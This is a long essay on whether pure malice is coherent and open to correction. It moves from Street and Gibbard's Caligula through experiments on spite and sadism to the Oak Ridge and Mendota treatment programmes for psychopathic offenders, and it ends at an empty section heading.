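### Street's defence of eccentrics

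Street calls people like Caligula and the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays "ideally coherent eccentrics". She thinks people's reasons for acting follow from the values they already hold. On her view, if Caligula's values are coherent and all favour suffering, he has reason to torture people. Many philosophers treat this conclusion as a good reason to reject her theory, but Street accepts it.

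Barros, who defends Street, thinks we resist this conclusion partly because we expect Caligula to be inconsistent. When people disagree about values, one of the first things they do is look for contradictions in each other's views, and with real people they nearly always find some. Gibbard's Caligula doesn't want friends or admiration, but this habit may lead us to imagine a human tyrant who does, and to assume that his cruelty must conflict with those wishes.

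Barros also cites experiments on whether ordinary people think that at least one side in a moral disagreement must be wrong. Participants often denied this, especially when the two sides came from very different cultures, though a large minority still accepted it. These experiments didn't ask about Caligula, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would judge him. They also measure people's opinions about moral disagreement, and those opinions could be mistaken.

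People can accept that Caligula has his own reasons without having to put up with him. A guard doesn't have to prove that Caligula has made a mistake before locking the dungeon. Barros argues that other people can be justified in trying to change what Caligula does because it conflicts with their values. They should care mainly about his behaviour, and about his values only because these affect it.

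The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about artificial intelligence. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

### Learning that he is wrong

Suppose the moral realists are right and Caligula has missed one fact after all, that torturing people is wrong. A philosopher shows him a proof, and he finds no gap in it and agrees that he has been doing wrong all his life. He might then stop torturing people, or he might continue while still accepting that it is wrong.

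Moral realism doesn't settle whether Caligula would stop torturing people after seeing a proof that torture is wrong, because people can learn a truth without wanting anything different. If he had tortured people because he thought it was his duty, the proof would take away his reason. But he did it because he wanted them to suffer, and the proof gives him no reason to think torture causes less suffering than he believed, so his preference didn't depend on his moral mistake.

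Even people who want to act well face a related gap. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if there are moral truths and we know many of them, knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do.

So a moral argument can reform Caligula only if he can learn a moral truth and learning it changes what he wants. Motivational internalism would support the second condition, but how much it helps depends on how closely it links moral judgement to motivation.

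The most demanding version of this view holds that a sincere moral judgement always overrides competing desires, so Caligula would have to stop if he judged his cruelty wrong. Few philosophers accept this, since people often do things they think are wrong. If the judgement provides only some motivation, he might hesitate briefly and then continue.

In Smith's version, a fully rational person desires whatever they believe is desirable. Someone who believes an outcome is desirable but doesn't desire it, as might happen in depression, has an incoherent psychology. An ideally coherent Caligula who accepted that his victims' safety was desirable would therefore have to start wanting it.

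An actual tyrant could accept the same conclusion and remain incoherent. He could also remove the incoherence by persuading himself that the proof was bad. Even if a critic convinced him that he was irrational, this would change his behaviour only if he cared about being rational.

### The amoralist

The main objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong and doesn't care at all. The philosopher David Brink pressed this objection in the 1980s. If we can coherently imagine such a person, then someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, and it seems easy enough to imagine Caligula being like this even after he has seen the proof.

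One reply, from the philosopher R. M. Hare, is that people like this use moral words in inverted commas. When they call an act wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong. This may be true of many people who are indifferent to morality, but not of Caligula, who checked the proof himself and could go on to decide that some acts everyone else approves of are wrong.

Smith offered a different reply, comparing moral understanding with understanding colour. Someone blind from birth might learn to apply colour words correctly with a device that detects colours, but we might still doubt that she fully grasps what red is. In the same way, an amoralist might sort acts correctly into right and wrong without fully grasping either idea. Externalists answer that the comparison assumes what Smith needs to prove, that being motivated by moral judgements is part of understanding morality, as seeing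 is perhaps part of understanding colour.

Internalists can deny that Caligula judges torture wrong and does it anyway, by arguing that his judgement isn't a real moral judgement. Even if they are right, his victims are no better off. He has already followed the whole proof, so it is hard to know what else anyone could tell him.

Smith also had a positive argument for internalism. When good people change their minds about a moral question, their motivation usually changes too. For example, someone whose friend convinces her that she has been supporting the wrong party will normally want to vote differently. Externalists explain this by saying that good people want to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be. Smith objected that good people would then care about rightness for its own sake, when they should care directly about other people. Whoever is correct, the pattern concerns people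 who are already good. It suggests that honest moral argument has a fair chance of changing someone who has been cruel by mistake, but it is little evidence of how Caligula would respond.

Smith himself accepts that people can act on aims they don't see as justified. He thinks especially perverse people can be motivated by considerations they know count against what they are doing. Caligula could therefore treat the wrongness of torture as one more attraction, in which case the philosopher's proof that torture is wrong would strengthen his desire to do it.

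### Possible people and actual people

None of the four arguments against Caligula clearly succeeds, so he is probably possible, but that doesn't make him likely. Gibbard's example works because it leaves out everything that might motivate Caligula to act differently, and Barros thinks it is virtually impossible to meet anyone whose values are fully coherent. A brutal commander, for example, might also want his daughter to respect him. Showing him that he can't have both might lead him to give up the brutality, or he might stop caring what she thinks. Whether real rulers would come to resemble Caligula if they were better informed and more reflective is a separate question, which people were still debating in 2026.

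Caligula's preference also needn't be permanent. No fact or argument would remove it, but a brain injury might, or he might lose interest as he grew old. Gibbard's example is imaginary, so it isn't evidence of how many people share the preference, and it would work equally well if nobody ever had.

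## Laboratory tests of cruelty and spite

Experimenters test whether people want harm for its own sake by giving them a chance to hurt a stranger for no gain and counting how many do. Economists usually let one person destroy part of another's earnings, sometimes at a cost to the destroyer. Paying to make someone else worse off is spite. Psychologists more often look for sadism, so they also ask whether people enjoy causing harm.

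A person who destroys a stranger's money for no gain may still be acting on a belief. They may think the stranger does not deserve the money, expect the stranger to strike first, or guess that the experimenter wants to see some destruction. An experiment is evidence of intrinsic malice only if its design makes these beliefs irrelevant or at least measures them.

### Burning undeserved money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested 116 people, mostly students, in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* The players sat behind screens in groups of four and placed bets on a computer. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet got more to bet with, and later a gift, so they had about £11 on average while the others had about £6. Everyone could see this. Each player could then pay between 2p and 25p to "eliminate" a pound of someone else's money, though nobody could gain anything by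 it.

In the sessions at Warwick University, 62.5% of players burned someone else's money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. The price of doing so made little difference until it reached 25p. Some players might have misunderstood the rules, so in about half of these sessions the experimenters explained them aloud and checked each person's understanding. Among players who heard the explanation and seemed to follow it, 58% still burned money.

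Most of this burning probably wasn't pure malice. Players without the gift burned undeserved money more readily than money won by betting. Players with the gift seem to have expected the others to burn their money, and to have retaliated in advance. Zizzo and Oswald created the unfairness on purpose, so the design doesn't rule out either motive. But the players without the gift correctly believed that the others had done nothing to earn it, so better information wouldn't have changed their minds, though a fairer way of sharing out the money might have.

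Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* tested a version in which the computer carried out only one randomly chosen player's decision. A player whose decision counted therefore had no actual burning to retaliate against. Almost half of the players still burned, and three out of four seemed to want to bring down whoever was richest. Fear is therefore a poor explanation for much of the burning, but envy or a concern for fairness could still explain it.

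### The joy-of-destruction game

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) paired 40 undergraduates at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In each round, the students earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. To remove unfairness, the experimenters let chance determine how many advertisements each student evaluated, so partners could expect equal pay. Each student could then destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's pay, at no cost or benefit to themselves. In the open version, victims could see exactly what their partner had done. In the hidden version, each student also lost a random amount of up to €1.60, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of the damage came from their partner.

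Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Envy doesn't explain this well, because students who had earned little, and were probably poorer than their partners, didn't destroy significantly more. Revenge for earlier rounds doesn't explain it well either, because students in the hidden version didn't respond to how much they had just lost. Abbink and Sadrieh also tried to disguise the purpose of the study by spending most of the time on the advertisements. They concluded that people enjoy being nasty, but admitted that some students might have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same.

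Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, had people play a similar game only once and made them pay to destroy money. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these games, report that 25.8% of players destroyed money when they could hide what they had done and 10% when they couldn't. Of those who did so in the hidden version, 56.3% expected others to destroy their money. Those who destroyed money without expecting this made up about 11% of all players in the hidden version, and little more than 1% in the open version. Some players may have claimed to expect an attack in order to excuse their own, in which case the 11% and 1% estimates are too low.

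A cleaner way to remove fear is to let only one player attack. The results then vary a good deal:

- Abbink and de Haan ran a "first-strike" game, in which a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to hit back. When both could strike, the destruction rate reached 77.8%. When only one could, nobody did.
- In a simpler first-strike game by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the players struck when both could, and 4% when only one could. Given a way to defend themselves instead, most of the would-be strikers took it.
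- Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of players used a one-sided power to destroy.
- Chowdhury and colleagues found a rate of about 11% among Americans playing online, who knew nothing about the other person's income or politics. Destruction was free in this game, so it doesn't show that anyone would have paid for it.

In the first-strike games, fear explains nearly all of the attacks. The players' fear had some basis, because an opponent who is also afraid and armed may well strike. If someone told them the opponent was harmless, that could be false, and believing it could hurt them. But in the other two games, more than a tenth of players harmed someone who couldn't harm them.

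Players who chose to destroy might have been trying to please the experimenter. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia, in which Vorlaufer varied who could learn what a player had done. The destruction rate was 29.8% when the experimenter could identify the destroyer but the other players couldn't, and 15.8% when players had to tell the experimenter in person. If players had thought the experimenter wanted destruction, they should have found it easier to admit. But the rate was only 19.4% when even the experimenter couldn't identify them, so complete secrecy didn't lead to more destruction than secrecy from the other players alone.

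Players may also destroy things out of boredom when the game gives them nothing else to do. Müller and colleagues found that giving players another activity significantly reduced destruction. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, accept that boredom may explain some choices in the simplest games, but they cite one experiment that tried to control for it and still found people destroying money.

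### How far the setting matters

Karakostas and colleagues combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed money in about 30% of the cases where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum. The rate was 60% in games designed around feuds and 14% in games about cooperation, so the average depends heavily on which games researchers run. After allowing for other differences, published studies found less destruction than unpublished ones, so journals don't seem to have exaggerated the problem by favouring nasty results.

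An appendix, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, gives rates of anti-social behavior of 22% in money-burning games and 33% in joy-of-destruction games. If envy were the main motive, one might expect a lower rate in joy-of-destruction games, since they give players equal endowments. But the games also differ in other ways, such as price and secrecy, so this comparison is only suggestive.

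Small changes in the setting can greatly change how many people act spitefully. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago report, 22% of people destroyed money, but nobody did if they had hugged beforehand. Hardship seems to increase spite. Among herders in southern Namibia, Prediger and colleagues found that 40% of those from areas with poor pasture paid to destroy someone's income, compared with 23.3% from better areas. Fear doesn't fully explain this gap, since the rates were 22% and 7% even among herders who didn't expect an attack.

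Company can also lead people to do wrong, as Augustine thought it had when he stole the pears. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues found that people are more willing to pay to harm others when they decide in a group. Jeon and Mago, whose figures cover more than 10,000 participants, report that the rate rose from roughly 4% to 13%. It fell again when others could see what each person chose or when the group had to discuss its reasons. These changes did not require anyone to learn anything new about the victim.

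### Punishing people who cooperate

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that some people harmed those who had just helped them. The researchers put 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat, into anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each student received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute them to a shared project. Every token contributed earned 0.4 tokens for each of the four members. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each earned 32 a round, but any individual earned more by keeping their own.

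After seeing what the others in their group had contributed, students could spend a token to reduce another member's earnings by three tokens. Many used this to punish people who had contributed less than they had. Some also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities, including Muscat and Athens, students punished generous members about as harshly as those who contributed little. Students cooperated less in cities with more antisocial punishment. Average contributions were 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and 5.7 in Athens.

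Revenge is a plausible explanation for the punishment of generous members. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished generous members more in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but could guess that it was someone who contributed a lot. Some may have guessed wrong, in which case their wish to hurt that person depended on a false belief. The experiment's design doesn't let us tell which students guessed correctly.

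The punishment may also have had motives other than revenge. Some students may have been suspicious of unusual generosity, disliked being shown up, or wanted to finish ahead of everyone else. A few may even have meant well and hoped to push the others to contribute more. Herrmann and colleagues didn't try to rule out all of these motives, but they found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. The students were all of similar age and class, so these differences seem to reflect a society's habits more than how many cruel people it contains. With only 16 cities, though, it's hard to say which habits matter.

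### Killing insects and blasting an opponent

Economists mostly infer enjoyment from what people are willing to destroy, but Buckels and colleagues asked about it directly. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and offered them a choice of four: killing insects, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. Three live pill bugs sat beside it in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs from the blades, so none were harmed.

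Of the students, 26.8% chose to kill, 26.8% chose to help, 33.8% chose the toilets and 12.7% chose the ice water. The killers had the highest average scores on a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Among students with high scores, those who killed reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't.

The design of the study by Buckels and colleagues doesn't rule out that some students put pill bugs in the grinder without any wish to cause suffering. A student might think that the bugs feel nothing and that a study of unpleasant jobs needs somebody to do this one. Beliefs about the victim do seem to matter, since *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, reports that people who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. But such beliefs don't easily explain why killing was associated with high sadism scores. Disgust doesn't explain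 it either, because the association remained when Buckels and colleagues controlled for sensitivity to disgust.

The link is fragile, since it was statistically significant only when the analysis adjusted for gender and fear of bugs (p = .036, versus .10 without those adjustments). The experiment also doesn't show that a quarter of students like killing, because Buckels and colleagues left out any pleasant alternative on the grounds that nearly everyone would have chosen it.

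Their other study, again with 71 students, had a supposedly human victim. Students raced an opponent to press a button, and the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The opponent, who didn't exist, always chose a blast level of zero, and the students could see this. Some students had to earn each blast by doing an easy but very dull task, counting how often a letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense.

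Students with high scores for sadism or psychopathy (here meaning a callous and impulsive personality, not a diagnosis) blasted their opponent more when blasting took no work. When it required work, only sadism was associated with doing it. Fear of retaliation is an unlikely motive, since the students knew after the opening round that their opponent wasn't attacking them. Students with higher sadism scores even tended to increase their blasts after learning this. Envy is also unlikely, because the students won six of the eight rounds.

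The study does less to rule out the possibility that some students suspected there was no opponent and pressed the button out of curiosity. Only 39 students were in the group that had to work, and once the analysis allowed for gender and the other dark traits, the result fell short of the usual standard for significance (p = .08). The result is promising but needed repeating with many more people.

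Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, reported eight studies of sadism and aggression with 2,255 participants. Some participants chose how loud a noise to play into another person's headphones, and others chose how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive towards both innocent people and people who had provoked them. Psychopathy and impulsivity didn't account for this link.

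More recent work points the same way. In *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (2025), researchers offered people points for approaching unpleasant pictures, and those with higher sadism scores would do it for fewer points. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025), participants read scenes of people being hurt, and those with higher sadism scores reported more positive feelings about the scenes and more willingness to do something similar. These are weaker tests than the noise blasts, because looking at a picture doesn't hurt anyone and saying you would hurt someone requires no sacrifice.

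### How sadists feel afterwards

In one of the eight studies, the experimenters told half of the participants that their noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only a little annoying. People with high sadism scores enjoyed their aggression more than others did if they thought the victim had suffered, and less if they thought it had done no harm. So their pleasure depends on a belief, but with a real victim that belief is usually true. The psychologist David Chester suggests that showing sadists that their victims aren't suffering might discourage them, though nobody has properly tested this. It would also be honest only when the victims weren't suffering.

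The pleasure didn't last. Soon after the aggression, people with high sadism scores reported more sadness and anger. Chester compares this to a hangover and suspects that sadists may look for another victim to make themselves feel better, much as some drinkers treat a hangover with another drink.

If sadists expect cruelty to leave them happier, they may be mistaken, and someone could truthfully tell them that they will probably feel worse by the evening. But some may already expect this, just as many drinkers expect a hangover, and then they aren't making a mistake. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask people beforehand how they thought they would feel and compare their answers with how they did feel. Even if a sadist's forecast is wrong, correcting it would give him a reason to hold back for his own sake, and he might still want to see someone suffer.

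Cruel pleasure also may not always be followed by a worse mood. Greitemeyer (2018), in *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, found that people with higher sadism scores were in a better mood after playing a violent game, perhaps because games don't hurt anyone real. In the insect study, too, sadistic students who killed insects reported more pleasure afterwards than sadistic students who chose another job. Buckels and colleagues thought the second group may have regretted their choice.

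### How common and how heritable

None of these experiments gives a good estimate of how many people are sadists. Scores on questionnaires about enjoying cruelty fall along a range, so the number of "sadists" depends on where researchers draw the line. Psychology students who take part for course credit also aren't representative of the public. Clinical figures are presumably higher than the rate in the general population because they come from selected groups such as offenders. *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, a study of fire setting, cites a sample of female offenders in which about 12% had a sadistic disorder and about another 9% had raised levels of sadism.

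The one-sided money games suggest that about one person in ten will harm a stranger without being afraid, at least when the harm is small and costs them little. But the rates in individual experiments range from zero to 15.5%, and someone who destroys 80 cents once may not enjoy cruelty in general.

There is even less evidence about inheritance. *Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (2025) describes the dark traits (psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism) as moderately heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for a moderate share of the variation in these traits within a given population. This claim covers the traits as a group, so it doesn't show how heritable sadism is by itself, let alone the choice to burn a stranger's money.

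A heritable trait also needn't be fixed or intrinsic. Short sight is heritable, but glasses correct it. Someone might inherit a suspicious temperament that makes him quick to believe others are plotting against him, and his malice would then depend on those beliefs.

Researchers also disagree about whether sadism is a separate trait from psychopathy. *Adaptiveness of dark personalities* suggests that the two may be aspects of one trait. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a 2026 review, reports only moderate correlations between them, including one of 0.24 for general sadism across several studies. If the review is right, many psychopaths aren't especially sadistic, and evidence about whether psychopathic offenders respond to treatment may not apply to sadists.

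### From 80 cents to mass killing

In the one-sided games and the noise-blast experiments, some people seem willing to hurt a stranger who is no threat to them and has done nothing wrong. This suggests that Hume was too optimistic in doubting that pure malice exists. There is reasonably good evidence that these people do it for pleasure when the harm is mild.

We can learn much less from these laboratory tests about people who want thousands of deaths. If one person in 100,000 would kill on that scale if they could, even the 24,086 participants that Karakostas and colleagues counted would probably include no such person. And if roughly a tenth of people will destroy a stranger's money for no reason, but almost none of them ever kill anyone, whatever moves them can't be enough to produce a mass killer.

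People who want mass death might be at the far end of the same scale, enjoying cruelty much more than the students in the coffee-grinder experiment did. They might also have different motives, such as fear, revenge or religious duty, which these experiments mostly try to exclude. Sadistic pleasure could even be a poor motive for mass killing, because someone who releases a poison and leaves may never see anybody suffer. In Chester's studies, the pleasure depended on believing that a particular victim was in pain, and Buckels and colleagues thought that killing in person appealed to sadists most.

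Malice is also unusually easy in the laboratory. Harming someone takes a few seconds and carries no risk of arrest, and the players have little else to do. A person who plans an attack for months has many chances to cool down and must keep wanting it through a lot of tedious work. Having students count letters in nonsense text tests that kind of persistence only slightly, and all they could earn was the chance to make a loud noise.

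## Treatment of psychopathic offenders in Ontario and Wisconsin

Students who blast a stranger with noise for fun may want harm for its own sake, but one laboratory session can't show whether that preference is fixed. Treatment programmes for violent offenders give better evidence because researchers can follow people for years after their release. Much of the debate about treating psychopathy concerns two programmes. Psychopathic men treated at Oak Ridge in Ontario were more likely to commit violence afterwards than similar untreated men, while adolescents treated at Mendota in Wisconsin were less likely to do so than similar untreated adolescents.

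### What the psychopathy checklist measures

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, deceit, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Researchers often measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which scores a person 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. As Olver explains in *Treatment of psychopathic offenders*, the usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30 points out of 40, though researchers working only from old files often use 25. Roughly 1% of the public and 15% to 25% of prisoners are psychopaths. Scores on the personality items, such as superficial charm and lack of remorse, barely change over a person's life, but scores on the items about an impulsive, criminal way of living fall steeply after about age 40.

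Many psychopaths aren't especially sadistic, so these programmes are better evidence about whether callous violence can change than about whether cruelty for pleasure can. But like a sadist, a robber who knocks a woman down for her handbag and feels nothing for her may know that he is hurting her. If so, he has no false belief about her for anyone to correct.

### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge was the maximum-security division of a mental hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Morgan (2020), the trial judge in *Barker v. Barker*, a lawsuit by 28 former patients, recounts its history. Until the 1960s Oak Ridge mostly kept its patients locked up, often for life. In 1965 its superintendent hired a psychiatrist, Elliott Barker, to find a treatment that might allow some patients to leave. The hospital couldn't afford conventional psychotherapy, so Barker borrowed the idea of a therapeutic community, in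 which patients treat one another.

Barker also took ideas from the philosopher Martin Buber. Barker believed that violent patients had never learned to talk openly with other people, and that they would stop being violent once they could. His theory is a little like Socrates' view of wrongdoing, since in both, people do wrong because of something they have not yet learned.

Patients spent up to 80 hours a week in groups, confronting each other about their behaviour. To break down their defences, the unit gave them LSD, amphetamines and scopolamine, a drug that can cause delirium. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) describes groups of naked men who spent up to two weeks in a room called the "total encounter capsule", eating through tubes in the walls. Patients could not opt out. The unit had three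 nurses for 150 patients, and patients it called teachers decided whom to restrain and for how long. A former director of the unit agreed at the trial that "nine times out of ten" these teachers were psychopaths.

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, looked at what happened to 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme. They compared them with untreated men of similar age, criminal history and offence, nearly all of whom had gone to prison instead, and followed both groups for an average of more than ten years. Skeem and colleagues give these reoffending rates:

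| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men, violent offence | 77% | 55% |
| Psychopathic men, any offence | 87% | 90% |
| Other men, violent offence | 22% | 39% |
| Other men, any offence | 44% | 58% |

*Reducing psychopathic violence*, by Reidy, Kearns and DeGue, gives a violent reoffending rate of 45% for untreated men without psychopathy, which would make the benefit of treatment for that group larger.

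If the programme caused the increase in violence, these results suggest that psychopathic men's violence depends partly on what happens to them. Rice and colleagues thought it remarkable that the programme had changed the men's rate of violence at all, even for the worse. Many people have nonetheless cited the results as proof that psychopaths are untreatable.

### Whether treatment taught manipulation

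A popular explanation is that therapy gave psychopathic men skills they could misuse, through years of practice at working out what other people felt and sounding sincere. A man who cared about others might use these skills to avoid a fight, but one who didn't might use them to find and control victims. This would explain why the same programme seemed to help one group and harm the other.

Skeem and colleagues describe a study of 278 men in seven English prisons that seemed to support this idea. Among men with high scores for the personality traits of psychopathy, 86% of those who took short courses in anger management and social skills were reconvicted, compared with 59% of those who didn't. But the researchers found a similar pattern for the prisons' educational and vocational courses. These seem unlikely to teach anyone to manipulate people, so the men who took courses may have differed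 in some other way from those who didn't.

Another apparent confirmation came from a clinic for sex offenders in Ontario, but later research didn't support it. In 1999, Seto and Barbaree reported that men with higher psychopathy scores who behaved well in treatment were especially likely to commit serious new offences, perhaps because they had fooled their therapists. Olver reports that with a longer follow-up and better police records, violent reoffending was 34% among the well-behaved men and 30% among the badly behaved, which wasn't a significant difference. In a later study of 418 men from the clinic, which used a stricter definition of psychopathy, the psychopathic men who had behaved badly were about twice as likely as the others to commit new sexual offences.

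The abuse at Oak Ridge could explain the results as well as any lesson in empathy could. The unit put psychopathic men in charge of weaker patients and let them tie people up, which may have taught them that they could gain by dominating others. Psychopathic patients also spent more time in seclusion and in a disciplinary programme, and men who received these punishments were more likely to reoffend. According to Skeem and colleagues, nobody seemed to have checked whether treatment still made a difference after accounting for these punishments. Morgan found two psychiatrists and the Ontario government liable for harming patients, and northeastNOW's *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse* (2020) quotes his finding that degradation was "part of the design". The results are therefore weak evidence of what humane treatment would do.

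The comparison also has weaknesses. Rice and colleagues chose the untreated men years later and scored everyone's psychopathy from hospital files. Reidy and colleagues point out that the two groups still differed after matching. For example, more of the treated men had schizophrenia, and more had committed their original offence for sexual reasons. But the treated men who weren't psychopathic did better than their untreated counterparts, so these differences could explain the extra violence only if they mattered much more among psychopathic men. The harm was probably real, but we can't tell from the study whether the men learned to manipulate people, learned to bully them, or were just damaged by what the unit did to them.

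### Mendota

Wisconsin opened the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in 1995 for boys who were too aggressive for its ordinary juvenile prisons. According to *Cognitive Training for Very High Risk Incarcerated Adolescent Males*, about half of the boys there had killed someone or put a victim in hospital, and half had become involved in crime before age ten.

The programme's founders thought punishment could make such boys worse. A boy breaks a rule, staff punish him, he defies them, and they punish him again, until defiance is most of what he does. The programme's approach, known as decompression, tries to break this cycle. Gary Maier, who had run the Oak Ridge unit for much of the 1970s, wrote a 1988 paper on decompression with two others.

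CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes how Mendota differs from an ordinary juvenile prison. Boys have their own rooms in units of about 15, with one psychologist for every 20 boys instead of one for every 75. When a boy becomes violent, staff increase security but also give him more therapy, so he can't escape treatment by misbehaving. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) describes a points system that rewards each boy every day for how he behaved the day before. Boys can earn points without feeling remorse, and the system may suit callous adolescents, who seem to respond to rewards but respond less to punishment than other badly behaved adolescents do.

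Michael Caldwell, a psychologist at Mendota, and Gregory Van Rybroek published the first large comparison in 2005. They followed 101 boys who had completed treatment and 147 who had stayed at Mendota briefly before returning to ordinary juvenile prisons. Over about four and a half years, the treated boys went longer before committing a violent offence. The groups did not differ significantly in minor offences.

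A second comparison dealt specifically with psychopathy. In *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features*, Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues (2006) studied 141 boys whose average score on the youth version of the checklist was high; 56 had Mendota's full treatment and 85 had the usual treatment in juvenile prisons. In the two years after release, the boys from the juvenile prisons were more than twice as likely to reoffend violently, but the two groups hardly differed in reoffending overall. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that minor crime depends more on a boy's circumstances than on his personality. Caldwell later again found less violence in a larger group, followed for between two and six and a half years.

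### How selection could produce the effect

Staff at the juvenile prisons chose which boys went to Mendota, so assignment wasn't random. They sent boys they couldn't manage and took them back when they thought ordinary rehabilitation would work. That should have left Mendota with the harder cases, which would make its results more impressive. But staff may also have noticed things that never reached the files, such as a supportive grandmother or a boy's growing friendship with his therapist. If boys with these advantages were more likely to stay, the treated group might have been less violent later even without treatment. In the 2005 comparison, that group also included only boys who had stayed until Mendota recommended their release, so it may leave out boys who did badly and left early.

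Caldwell and his colleagues tried to correct for this with propensity scores. They used each boy's record, including his age at first arrest and earlier violence, to estimate how likely he was to be in the treatment group, and adjusted the comparison for it. This method corrects only for recorded differences. In the 2006 comparison, 41% of the treated boys and 72% of the others were African American. The researchers counted charges, so if police were quicker to charge Black teenagers, some of the apparent benefit could come from policing.

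Selection is less likely to explain the whole effect because only serious and violent crime fell. If Mendota had kept the more promising boys, we would expect them to commit fewer crimes of every kind. To produce this result, Mendota would have had to select boys who were less prone to serious and violent crime but no less prone to other crime. That is possible, but treatment seems the simpler explanation.

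Even so, we don't know which part of the Mendota programme worked, because the boys had rewards, small units, intensive therapy and unusually patient staff all at once. Chinchilla and colleagues also note that nobody appears to have tested the approach on boys elsewhere, so the results may depend largely on Mendota's staff.

### Evidence from other programmes

Adult programmes have less dramatic results. Olver describes a comparison of 32 psychopathic men who completed a violence-reduction programme in Saskatchewan with 32 similar untreated men. Similar numbers were reconvicted in each group, but the treated men received only a little over half as much prison time for their new offences, which suggests that the offences were less serious. Reidy and colleagues' review includes a comparison of treated and untreated sex offenders in Ontario that found no benefit for psychopathic men or for anyone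 else.

Skeem and colleagues studied 871 psychiatric patients who weren't in prison. Among those with high psychopathy scores, 6% of patients who had attended at least seven therapy sessions were violent in the first follow-up period, compared with 23% of those who had attended fewer. The difference later disappeared. Critics also objected that the less dangerous patients may have been more likely to stay in therapy.

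Reviewers have become more hopeful, to varying degrees. *Adult Criminals With Psychopathy*, a 2014 review, concludes that treatment reduces reoffending among psychopathic criminals, as it does among others, and finds no good evidence that they exploit it. Olver thinks appropriate treatment may help them if they stay in it, but Reidy and colleagues still think some treatments may increase violence. In a 2026 review, Chinchilla and colleagues call the evidence for treating adolescents preliminary and report that psychopathic traits usually make programmes less effective. *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation* (Camara, Sergiou and colleagues, 2026) found only one study of such stimulation in psychopathic people, and it showed no effect.

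### Changing conduct, character or beliefs

Olver recommends a model in which staff manage a man's charm and bullying so that he stays in treatment, but don't try to make him warm or empathetic. They work instead on the things that lead him to offend, such as drug use, poor control of his temper and criminal attitudes. If this succeeds, he may hurt fewer people even if he remains as callous as before.

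The personality itself might be easier to change in children. Chinchilla and colleagues cite trials in which a specially adapted therapy for parents and preschool children, averaging four and a half years old, reduced the children's callousness. In *Treatment-related changes in psychopathy features and behavior in adolescent offenders* (2012), Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues used a questionnaire to track the traits of 127 boys treated at Mendota. According to Reidy and colleagues, the boys became less callous and impulsive, and those changes predicted better behaviour. But the boys were describing themselves, and may have learned which answers sounded good.

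Mendota's points system shows how conduct could improve without correcting a mistaken belief. Suppose a boy enjoys frightening people and knows how frightened they are. Losing the next day's rewards whenever he threatens someone gives him a reason to stop, and after a year he may have lost the habit. The difference in violence lasted for years after the boys went home and the rewards ended, so the treated boys were probably doing more than behaving well for points. Some may also have changed their beliefs. A boy who had always assumed that adults were against him could have learned otherwise from patient staff, and the studies don't separate this from the effect of the rewards.

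People can also understand others better without becoming less violent. Reidy and colleagues describe a Dutch study by Chakhssi and colleagues of secure-hospital patients who had all committed serious violence. Over 20 months of treatment, psychopathic patients improved as much as the others in communication, insight and taking responsibility. But about a quarter of the psychopathic patients became more physically violent, and most of the rest didn't change. The study had no untreated group, so treatment may not have caused the increase, but the new insight didn't prevent it. Barker had expected men who learned to communicate to stop wanting to hurt people. If a man never cared how his victims felt, advice about other people may only make him better at using them.

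Mendota could reward a boy every day because he was locked up and staff saw nearly everything he did. Nobody has that kind of control over a man planning an attack at home, which limits the practical use of rewards.

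## Correcting false beliefs about opponents and conspiracies

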